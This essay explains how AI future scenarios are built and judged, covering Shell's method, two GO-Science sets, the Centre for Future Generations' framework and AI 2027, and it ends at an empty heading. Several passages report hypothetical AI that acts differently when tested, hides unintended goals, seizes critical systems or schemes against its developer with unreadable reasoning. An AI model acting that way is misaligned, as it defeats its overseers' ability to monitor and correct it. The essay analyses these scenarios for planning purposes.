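# Scenarios and named paths for the future of advanced AI: how they are built, used and received

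## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is a coherent account of how a future could come about, with or without a claim that it is likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date that can be checked against events. Governments, companies, forecasters and campaign groups use both to think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Readers often confuse the two because many scenarios include dates and some forecasters explain their numbers with a story.

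The difference between a scenario and a forecast shows in questions such as what happens if AI systems learn to do AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, describes a workshop on the subject. Participants broadly agreed that leading AI companies were using their own systems to speed up research, but they disagreed sharply about how far this could go.

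A forecaster might say there is a 60 percent chance that AI systems will do more than half of the research at some leading company by the end of 2028. If that doesn't happen, the forecaster has missed. One miss shows little, because a forecaster who says 60 percent expects to miss four times in ten. The fair test is whether, over a long record, about 60 percent of the events given a 60 percent chance happened. A less obvious mistake is to forecast something outsiders can't check. The best evidence on how much research AI does is internal company data, as Sarma and colleagues note, and the companies keep it private.

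A planner might instead publish a scenario set, which is several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities. Sarma and colleagues describe three expert positions that could form such a set. In the gradual version, AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then a great deal, and the public sees the effects of each step before the next. In the rapid version, each advance in AI research inside a laboratory speeds up the next, and years of progress take months or weeks. In the bottleneck version, shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight slow progress, and a decade or more separates AI that can do all the research from AI that far exceeds people. These futures cannot all happen, so the planner has not made a mistake when some of them don't. The planner does make a mistake by including a future that contradicts itself, offering three variants of one expectation, or leaving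 out the kind of future that then happens.

Someone with a policy to propose might write a recommendation scenario, a story of what should happen. Suppose that in 2027 the leading companies agree to report how much of their research is done by AI, an independent body finds that the share has jumped, and the companies hold back their next systems until outsiders have tested them. The writer need not think this likely, and it would be unfair to call the story false just because no government adopted the policy. The scenario fails if the policy would not work even in the world of the story, for instance because a company could gain by falsifying its figures.

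A named path is a labelled direction for AI development, presented as one of a few choices. A campaign might offer its audience two, say "the runaway path" and "the human path". Assessing these paths means examining their framing, because the way options are selected and labelled makes some features of a question prominent and hides others. The campaign may have left out a third option, or chosen a label that presupposes which option is right. Later events will rarely expose such mistakes, because people can observe only the course that was taken.

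Many documents mix scenarios with forecasts. Their authors may be tempted to claim credit for a forecast if the story comes true and to say it was only a scenario if it does not. The fair course is to hold them to what they claimed at the time of writing.

### The terms

Scenario writers use several terms for powerful AI that have different meanings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Both terms describe what a system can do, while "transformative AI" refers to any AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, an essay by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, argues for this last term because a collection of narrower systems could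 automate a large share of today's tasks, and so transform society, without any of them being an AGI. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.) Conversely, an AGI could exist inside a company for some time before it changed much outside.

Takeoff is a period of rapidly accelerating AI progress, usually because AI does AI research. Sarma and colleagues explain that people who argue about whether it will be slow or fast define those terms differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling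 means growth of about 19 percent a year, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

Two more terms recur in the stories themselves. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. Releasing a model this way matters to a plot because the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

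### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario planning grew out of military strategy. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow. He had no series of past nuclear wars to extrapolate from, and he thought that planners who refused to imagine a nuclear war would plan badly. Kahn and a colleague, Anthony Wiener, later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decision points. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, cites this definition and lists the criteria that practitioners have since added. Each scenario should be plausible (meaning only that it could happen), internally consistent and relevant to the decision at hand, and it should challenge the organisation's expectations. The scenarios in a set should also differ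 in structure.

Business took up the method through the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the company's scenarios, two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise about the year 2000 that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967. Shell planned from forecasts at that time. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack criticized forecasts because they are often right, since the world often does not change, and so people come to rely on them until they fail. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts had the American economy growing by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent.

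Wack's first scenarios were not much help either. They combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low growth, that managers could see no way to act on. The team then tried to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled but had not yet shown its effects. Wack's example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which means that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days. The planners considered what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had vast reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, while Indonesia had a large population that needed the money but much less oil. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue, so those with the most oil had good reason to leave it in the ground, just as demand was rising.

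In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top managers. In one family, oil supply broke down around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. In the other, enough energy became available. The planners did not believe in this second family, but included it to show managers what their ordinary plans assumed. One scenario in it, "three miracles", required huge new oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident at a time when there would be no spare capacity to make up for lost supply. Shell's own exploration staff gave the necessary finds a 30 percent chance in each region. If the regions were independent, the chance of making those finds in three regions would be less than 3 percent.

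The oil crisis came in the autumn of 1973. Shell's scenarios had the mechanism right but the date wrong, and Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that they dealt with producers' revenues and oil supply, not with the war that preceded the embargo. They were a mixed success as forecasts, but a 2013 retrospective in Harvard Business Review says prediction was never really the purpose. The scenarios were meant to prepare managers for a surprise. Wack acknowledges that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that a good document was not enough, and that planners had to change managers' picture of the world.

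The evidence that scenarios prepare planners for surprise is therefore weaker than the claim's fame suggests. Much of it comes from the man who ran Shell's programme, and there is no way to know how Shell would have done without scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence that the method corrects planners' biases mixed. *Ghost in a Shell* goes further and treats the usual story as partly a myth, which consultants and a company history by economic historians paid by Shell helped to spread. It says Shell also used scenarios to gain influence, showing the early ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Wack mentions these government briefings too, but as a service to the countries concerned. On either account, planners were using scenarios to persuade outsiders almost from the start.

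### Scenarios about AI before 2025

One of the best-known early sets of AI scenarios appears in "Life 3.0" (2017), in which the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve ways the world might look after superintelligence arrives or humanity fails to reach it. In one, a benevolent AI runs everything. In another, an AI keeps a few humans like zoo animals, and in a third, a surveillance state permanently stops AI research. Tegmark gave no probabilities and asked readers which future they would want.

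Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) gives no dates, but it does claim that things will probably not go wrong through a sudden attack by a malicious machine. In the first half of the essay, society gets better and better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, and slowly loses the ability to steer towards what it cares about. In the second half, training produces systems that seek influence because influence helped them score well. These systems behave well until a shock makes many of them fail at once.

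Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021) described the development of AI year by year, in as much detail as he could give while still finding it realistic. Readers could therefore check it against events in a way they could not check Tegmark's list. It anticipated the spread of chatbots, models that reason by writing out intermediate steps, and the use of more computing power on each answer. Kokotajlo later led the work on AI 2027, the most widely read scenario that gives dates for its events.

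### The case for scenarios where forecasting is weak

In February 2024 Corin Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis, argued that better forecasters may not solve AI policy's forecasting problem. Experts disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong. Professional forecasters normally start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before), but nobody has one for the arrival of transformative AI. By one analysis, the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, though another analysis, of different questions, was more favorable. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) debate the risk of extinction for months, but the two groups' views did not converge.

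The forecasts in the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review are unstable. In 2023 the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. In the same 2023 survey, the median date for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. Part of that gap may reflect the time it takes to put machines to work, but Sarma and colleagues also attribute it to wording. They consider specific years unreliable, but they take it as a real signal that surveys, prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power have all moved towards earlier dates.

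They advise using forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies. A ministry picks situations that are possible, serious and hard to handle, such as a war over Taiwan, and prepares for them without first agreeing on how likely they are. Some preparations, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, are useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030 or 2050. Others make sense only on a particular timetable, and a set of scenarios helps planners tell the two kinds apart.

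Katzke's example of this reasoning comes from the AI company Anthropic, which considered three cases, in which making AI safe might be easy, moderately hard or close to impossible. The company planned to develop both safety techniques and ways of measuring whether a system is safe. If the problem is easy, the measurements show that the techniques work. If it is close to impossible, the techniques fail, and the company can use the measurements to convince everyone else of this. Because the measurements are useful in every case, Anthropic did not have to know which case it was in.

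Most decisions require someone to judge which scenario is likelier. A policy that helps if AGI arrives in five years, for example, may do harm if it takes thirty. Katzke accepts this, and presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that helps to find the questions worth forecasting. The method does not seem able to do without probabilities altogether, but it can show where a decision depends on them.

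### The pull of a vivid story

Planners choose scenarios partly for how serious the consequences would be. *AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis' research agenda, concentrates on transformative AI arriving within a decade because that would leave society little time to adapt. This is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, but when a scenario chosen for its danger is told in convincing detail, readers may come to think it is probable.

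*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper on the use of fictional AI scenarios in security policy, gives good reasons to consider possibilities without assigning them probabilities. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. In practice, they treated a small probability as zero. The paper also warns of the opposite error, which is to judge a detailed story too likely. Adding an event to a story cannot raise the probability of the whole, since P(A and B) is at most P(A) for any events A and B. A story of ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, has about a 35 percent chance of happening as told. Yet the added detail tends to make the story seem more likely to readers.

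Planners can also fixate on one scenario. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, an unlikely way for a war to start. Preparing for it meant keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. Publishing several scenarios instead of one only partly solves the problem, since decision-makers may still settle on a favourite.

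The paper's remedy is to depart from the present as little as possible, and in particular to avoid machine-learning methods that do not yet exist. That looks too strict, because a writer who followed it in 2020 would have had to leave out some of what Kokotajlo got right a year later. Sarma and colleagues record a better reply from defenders of detailed AI stories, which is that a story with explicit steps makes critics say which step they reject. This is useful, but it doesn't make the whole story more probable. Shell's planners got the benefit of detail without being misled about probability when they broke the "three miracles" future into its separate conditions and put odds on the oil finds. According to Wack, managers grasped how disruptive the coming change would be because they saw how improbable that story was.

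## Building a set of contrasting futures from uncertain factors

Shell's planners built their scenarios by asking what each oil producer would want. That is harder to do for advanced AI, because nobody knows what the systems will be able to do or who will own them. Several teams have instead used morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of a few uncertain factors' possible values and removing the combinations whose values do not fit together. The list may include futures nobody on the team would have thought of, but someone still has to choose the factors and decide which of the remaining combinations to write up.

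### Thirty-two combinations, five stories

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), by the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), is an example of this method. GO-Science built the scenarios quickly in 2023 to have results for that November's AI Safety Summit. It took advice from more than 70 experts and published the scenarios in April 2025.

The team began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems will be able to improve themselves, whether chips will be scarce and how much criminals will use AI. Even with only two outcomes each, 27 uncertainties give more than 134 million combinations. So the team grouped them under five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important to the outcome and hard to predict. For each of the five it described two extreme outcomes for 2030:

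- Capability: systems that respond to requests under human oversight, or an early AGI that acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals.
- Access: a few large companies control the best systems, or many small firms and open-source developers run their own.
- Safety: safeguards lag behind AI development, or keep pace with it.
- Use: AI plays a limited part in daily life and business, or a large one.
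- Global cooperation: countries withhold resources and regulate in different directions, or share resources and align their rules.

Two extremes for each of five factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science admits that real outcomes are not binary, and says it simplified them to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

Next, the team tested each extreme against the extremes of the other factors. Five factors form ten pairs and each pair can take four forms, so this takes 40 judgements, each simpler than judging a whole future. If the experts reject open access together with high cooperation, for example, that removes the 8 of the 32 futures that combine them. Four suitable rejections are enough to reduce the 32 futures to 13, the number on GO-Science's shortlist.

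Testing pairs does not always settle whether a whole future is coherent, though. The experts thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access and with low safety, but that low safety fitted best with open access. Each judgement is reasonable by itself, but somebody still has to decide whether a future with high capability, controlled access and low safety is coherent.

The experts then voted on the 13, and GO-Science settled on five that seemed sufficiently diverse and interesting. Because the five were not chosen for likelihood, a feature shared by four of them does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of coming about. Next, the writers turned each combination into a story and replaced the extremes with scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). For access, 5 means open.

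| Factor (2023 set) | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

### How different the five are

A simple way to check how much the scenarios in such a set differ is to add up the differences in score between each pair. Unpredictable Advanced AI and the Wild West differ by 2 on capability, 0 on access and 1 on each of the other three factors, for a total of 5 out of a possible 20. AI Disrupts the Workforce and Knife's Edge also differ by 5. The most distant pair is Unpredictable Advanced AI and AI Disappoints, at 13. The average over all ten pairs is 8.8. Scores drawn at random would average 8, so the voting spread the scenarios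 out only slightly more than chance would have.

Two scenarios with similar scores are worth comparing closely, because they are sometimes less alike than their scores. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, fairly narrow systems do what their operators expect and put many people out of work. In Knife's Edge, a company releases something like an AGI, and evaluators cannot tell whether it is behaving well or has recognised that they are testing it. A government would want retraining and welfare policies for the first scenario and a way to withdraw a dangerous system for the second. The scores don't reflect this difference partly because GO-Science gave Knife's Edge a 4 for safety, although the plot depends on whether the safety measures still work.

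Unpredictable Advanced AI and the Wild West are closer to being duplicates. In both, tools available to anyone spread faster than the authorities can deal with them. The main difference is how powerful the tools are. In the Wild West, criminals clone voices to commit fraud, while in Unpredictable Advanced AI, terrorist groups use autonomous agents to work on biological weapons.

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, although half of the original 32 combinations had cooperation at its high extreme. Only AI Disappoints reaches 3, and it is the scenario in which countries have the least to cooperate on. GO-Science still concludes that stronger international collaboration is a "low regret" policy, because harms are harder to manage when the measures against them are not global. This may well be right, but officials cannot use these scenarios to test it. None of the five describes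 a world with close cooperation, in which they could examine what countries gave up for it or whether some of them cheated.

### Why every future is a difficult one

GO-Science deliberately left new UK policy out of its scenarios so that officials could imagine a proposed law in each one and see whether it helped. If a scenario already included a successful British law, officials could not tell what their own proposal added.

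The scenarios assume no new policy, and most of the experts told GO-Science that governments would have to act to keep AI's risks in check and realise its benefits. If the experts are right, a future without new policy is unlikely to go well, so the team excluded every scenario that was largely benign. GO-Science says that better futures are possible, and that it would be implausible for the UK government to do nothing before 2030. The five scenarios are therefore not evidence that AI will go badly.

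Officials who see only troubled worlds learn where a policy fails to help, but they learn less about where it would prevent something good. GO-Science partly makes up for this with notes on trade-offs, such as the loss of some productivity if automation is slowed. It also recommends backcasting, in which officials start from a future they want and work back to the present. None of the five scenarios is such a future, so officials have to write it themselves.

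### The 2026 revision

The first set was already becoming outdated when it came out. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that the best systems can complete about half the time. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The measurements cover only software tasks, and a system that fails half the time is not reliable. Even so, the 2023 team had put systems limited to "call and response" at the bottom of its capability scale for 2030, and AI had already passed that level by 2026.

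The new scale starts higher, so the 1s and 3s in the two sets do not mean the same thing. A capability score of 1 now means that progress has slowed but AI in 2030 is still substantially more capable than it was in 2026.

| Factor (2026 set) | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
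| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

GO-Science groups the scenarios by three capability trajectories. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Slow Burn, people adopt AI cautiously and few lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, open-weight models come close to the best closed ones, which helps both small businesses and attackers.

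In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, companies use it mainly to produce more, and overall unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, they use it to replace staff, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. Because AI is equally capable in both scenarios, an official can see how much the outcomes depend on factors other than capability.

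In Take-Off, one of the five scenarios from 2026, AI automates AI research and comes to outperform experts at virtually everything. The leading system hides goals that its developers never intended and gains control of critical systems. Such a system is very close to superintelligence, which GO-Science treated in 2023 as a "wildcard", possible by 2030 but not likely, and kept out of its main set of scenarios.

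Labour displacement is the new factor. It used to be part of the use factor, but GO-Science separated the two to distinguish how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs. This makes possible a scenario like Augmented Growth, which scores 4 for adoption and only 2 for displacement. The new scenarios are also further apart than the old ones. The closest pair, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, differ by 8 out of a possible 24, or a third of the maximum, while the closest pairs in 2023 differed by a quarter.

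Four of the new scenarios clearly derive from earlier ones: Slow Burn from AI Disappoints, Open Frontier from the Wild West, Transformation Economy from AI Disrupts the Workforce, and Take-Off from Knife's Edge. GO-Science also merged themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, because it said that scenario overlapped with Knife's Edge. The two scenarios' scores differed by 11, the second-largest distance in the set, but both were about AI that slips out of its developers' control. The safety score should have captured this, but Unpredictable Advanced AI had a 1 and Knife's Edge a 4. The revision lowers the 4 to a 1 to match the story. Take-Off therefore combines high capability, controlled access, low safety and low cooperation. In 2023 the experts had thought that each of the last three fitted well with high capability, yet none of the original five scenarios combined all four.

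Unpredictable Advanced AI was the only scenario in which the most powerful systems were also open to anyone, and the merger left no equivalent. In the new set, full openness comes only with the lowest capability score, and in Take-Off the notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. Open Frontier covers some of the same danger, since its systems can run cyberattacks lasting weeks. But officials can no longer use the scenarios to test how a law would cope with a freely downloadable AGI.

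Augmented Growth is entirely new. GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and it is the first scenario in either set to score above 3 for cooperation. The score is high because allies, "including the EU and Five Eyes nations", have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, so the scenario assumes an important British decision on AI and strains the rule against UK policy. It seems hard to write a hopeful future in which one's own government does nothing, but this assumption means officials cannot use the scenario to test the effect of joining such an agreement.

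The scores are rough. GO-Science's account of the changes gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario has a 3. The one-point discrepancy doesn't change the story, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in score between scenarios.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a larger set of scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) narrate them year by year. The Centre explains separately how it chose the scenarios.

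The team started with 25 parameters that could change important decisions. It then kept those that were as causally independent of one another as possible, which left nine. Each is a question with a yes-or-no answer:

1. Can AI agents reliably carry out well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs?
2. Can AI speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold?
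3. Are the guardrails on closed models and biological design tools good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?
4. Does anyone know how to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work?
5. Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
6. Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
7. Are the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations publicly available?
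8. Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to outpace each other?
9. Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on binding limits to AI development?

These are much more precise than GO-Science's scales, and an outsider could check most of the answers. The test of causal independence also led the Centre to drop job losses, because they depend largely on what AI can do. GO-Science made them a separate factor a year later. GO-Science's choice looks better for a government. Even if one knows how capable AI is and how many firms use it, employment could still rise or fall, and a finance ministry needs to prepare for both.

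Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team removed some by ruling out pairs and triplets of answers, then grouped the rest by similarity into ten narratives, about as many as it thought readers could take in. After advice from outside experts and several rewrites, the team turned these into five scenarios with two endings each. In Plateau, AI runs into technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development. Arms Race is about the United States and China. In Take-off, AI automates AI research, which produces superintelligence.

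### Where judgement comes in

Each rule for removing combinations reflects a view about the world, even if it looks mechanical. The Centre for Future Generations is open enough about its rules that readers can disagree with them.

One rule excludes any future with an arms race but no automated AI research. This removes 128 of the 512 combinations, because ruling out one pair of answers eliminates a quarter of them. The Centre reasons that governments would probably not make AI a top security priority unless it was improving exponentially. But governments can also race because they expect AI to improve that fast, or because ordinary AI is useful to armies. In GO-Science's AI Disrupts the Workforce, countries race to get ahead of their adversaries even though the systems are fairly narrow and people worry less about AGI than before. So two teams using the same method disagreed about whether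 such a future is realistic.

The Centre also leaves out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It does not consider these futures unlikely, but it wanted to keep the set small and thought that misuse mattered more for policy. The effect shows in Plateau. In the ending called A Bright Winter, the open models are older or smaller ones, and they keep prices low and features widely available. In Decentralised Mayhem, a company releases the weights of a much stronger model with protections against tampering. A research collective breaks the protections in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Because the Centre excluded futures in which powerful open models are not misused on a large scale, the ten endings are no evidence that releasing such a model leads to disaster, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion from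 them.

The written rule also does not quite match this explanation. It names the pair "powerful open-weight models: yes; guardrails against misuse: no", which is the misuse case the Centre meant to keep. Changing the second answer to "yes" would not entirely fix the rule, because the Centre defines guardrails as protections on closed models and biological design tools. None of the nine questions asks whether people misuse open models.

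The Centre makes a similar slip over who is ahead. It rules out futures that combine a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement. It defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of definitions, but as at least a year where it explains the rule. The first definition is surely the one it meant. An American front-runner is by definition at least a year ahead of everyone, including the Chinese, so the American lead over China could not be less than a year. Under the second definition, the rule would exclude a coherent future in which one American company is far ahead of all its rivals.

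Even with that definition, the rule excludes too much. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone else, there would be a clear front-runner, and the leading American developer would be behind the Chinese one, so its lead would be less than a year. Taken literally, the rule excludes this future as a contradiction, although it is possible and the Centre simply did not expect it. GO-Science, by contrast, says that slower progress could make China more likely to overtake the United States.

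These slips don't ruin the set, because the Centre also discussed the narratives at length and revised them on advice, rather than relying on the rules alone. For instance, its first draft of Arms Race assumed that competition would end in acute conflict. After reviewers argued that a long standoff was also possible, the Centre wrote both endings. But the slips do suggest that the 512 combinations served more to prompt discussion than to filter the scenarios.

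The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* shows readers little of this process. It sorts its five scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that these two dimensions are not precisely defined and that each scenario's place on them is approximate. Even fast and gradual progress are hard to separate. A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem diverge over the result of a company's last enormous training run, which brings only modest gains in A Bright Winter but succeeds in Decentralised Mayhem, even though the latter is also called Plateau.

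### The same people in several rooms

The teams here did not work entirely separately, so any similarity between their futures is weaker evidence that those futures are worth preparing for. The 20 or so experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, as well as Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis and a former colleague. The Centre also drew on Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" when choosing its parameters, used AI 2027's projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own, and took part in a study group on AI scenarios that Convergence Analysis had founded.

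The British sets are partly connected to this circle. The Centre used GO-Science's first set as support for its choice of method. Two of the 16 outside experts GO-Science thanks in 2026, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had also advised the Centre. Both organisations rely on the same few data sources, notably METR and the research group Epoch AI.

This overlap does not make the scenarios wrong. Few people think about such things for a living, and a team that refused to consult them would probably do worse. The two sets also disagree about arms races, and their sources differed in part. The Centre kept people from industry out of its expert group, whereas GO-Science consulted Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. But Take-off in one set and Take-Off in the other both feature automated research and a race between the United States and China, and this resemblance should count for less than two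 independent findings would.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are. The Centre for Future Generations considered doing so but decided against it, because it wanted readers to take each future seriously and look at the decisions that lead there. GO-Science puts likelihood outside the scope of its report. It argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. GO-Science's five scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, since the world could move from Slow Burn into Take-Off after a breakthrough, so percentages that add up to 100 would have no clear meaning.

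The argument from deep uncertainty seems too strong. New data reduced the uncertainty between 2023 and 2026 by ruling out the low end of GO-Science's capability scale, and more data could reduce it further. Slow Burn depends on AI still being poor at producing new insights and at long, open-ended tasks in 2030, and each year's evidence will make that more or less plausible.

Both organisations also judge likelihood without giving numbers. In 2023, GO-Science removed combinations that it judged particularly implausible. In 2026, it described the middle trajectory as a continuation of current trends, which many readers will take to mean the expected one. One of the Centre for Future Generations' main lessons is that futures without disruption are unlikely.

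To compare its scenarios, the Centre estimated in an appendix how AI would score in each on a METR test of machine-learning research, where 1 is the level of a strong reference solution. It gave Take-off, its fastest scenario, a score of 1.21 for the end of 2025, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. On this measure, at least, the scenario that looks like the extreme case started where forecasters expected AI to be. A policymaker would want to know that, but it can't be seen from the scenarios themselves.

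A reasonable compromise is to assign probabilities to the questions underlying the scenarios rather than to the scenarios themselves. GO-Science's three trajectories are mutually exclusive and cover nearly all the possibilities, so it would make sense to ask experts how likely each one is. Several of the Centre's nine questions, such as whether anyone has released the weights of a model above a given size, are precise enough for a forecasting tournament.

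The numbers would not have to be exact to be useful. Suppose a safety rule would prevent a loss of 10 if AI takes off and cause a loss of 1 if it does not. If *p* is the chance of a take-off, the rule is worth having when 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 20 or 40 percent can still agree on the rule, but they cannot decide sensibly without considering whether the chance is above 9 percent.

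## Writing one dated timeline and checking it against events

A dated timeline tells a single story of the future month by month or year by year, so its writer has to settle on one answer at every step. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations instead each published several futures and declined to say how likely any of them was. The best-known dated timeline about AI is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. His team called the story its best guess, said it aimed for predictive accuracy, and denied that it was recommending anything. *AI 2027* is therefore a forecast as well as a scenario, and later events can be evidence against it.

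### How the team wrote it

Eli Lifland, the forecaster who wrote the first draft in early 2024, described the work on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Plenty of people said AI might take over, but the team thought nobody had worked through how that would happen. Lifland hoped a concrete story would give critics something to disagree with and feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote a few drafts to make them more engaging.

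The team wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then the next, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped that draft and repeated the whole process. Working forward like this is the reverse of the backcasting that GO-Science recommends. Each period has to follow from the one before, and the AI Futures Project reports that it was not trying to reach any particular ending. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies or AI systems, and on comments from more than 100 people.

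Several supplements with numerical forecasts accompany the story, but Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly based on them. Dean's forecast of computing power came early, and the team used it directly in the plot. For the AI systems' goals, the team listed hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late. By then, moving events to 2028 or halving the speed of the takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little. Those two supplements mainly explain the reasoning behind a date the team had already chosen, which matched Kokotajlo's estimate when the writing began.

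### The story up to September 2027

The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. The story tracks the speedup with a multiplier, the number of weeks the company would need without AI to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI.

| Date in the story | Multiplier | What happens |
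|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain's researchers write code |
| January 2027 | 3 | OpenBrain keeps a stronger system, Agent-2, to itself |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 automates coding completely |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person |

The multiplier covers only algorithms. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast. The March figure is low because OpenBrain still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, even though it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed.

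In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights (its trained parameters). The theft brings China close enough to the United States that both governments fear losing the AI race. By August, American officials are considering options from an arms control treaty to attacks on Chinese data centres, and Chinese attempts to negotiate fail.

Meanwhile, OpenBrain is losing the ability to check what its systems are doing. Agent-3 now reasons in long strings of numbers that people cannot read, instead of in written English. Its training rewards success at tasks, but rewards honesty only where someone can tell an honest answer from one that just looks honest. The same process produces Agent-4, which has its own goals and is willing to scheme against the company. The team says the story would be importantly different, and more hopeful, if the systems that first automate AI research still reasoned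 in mostly faithful English, because misaligned AI would then be much easier to notice.

### One vote, two endings

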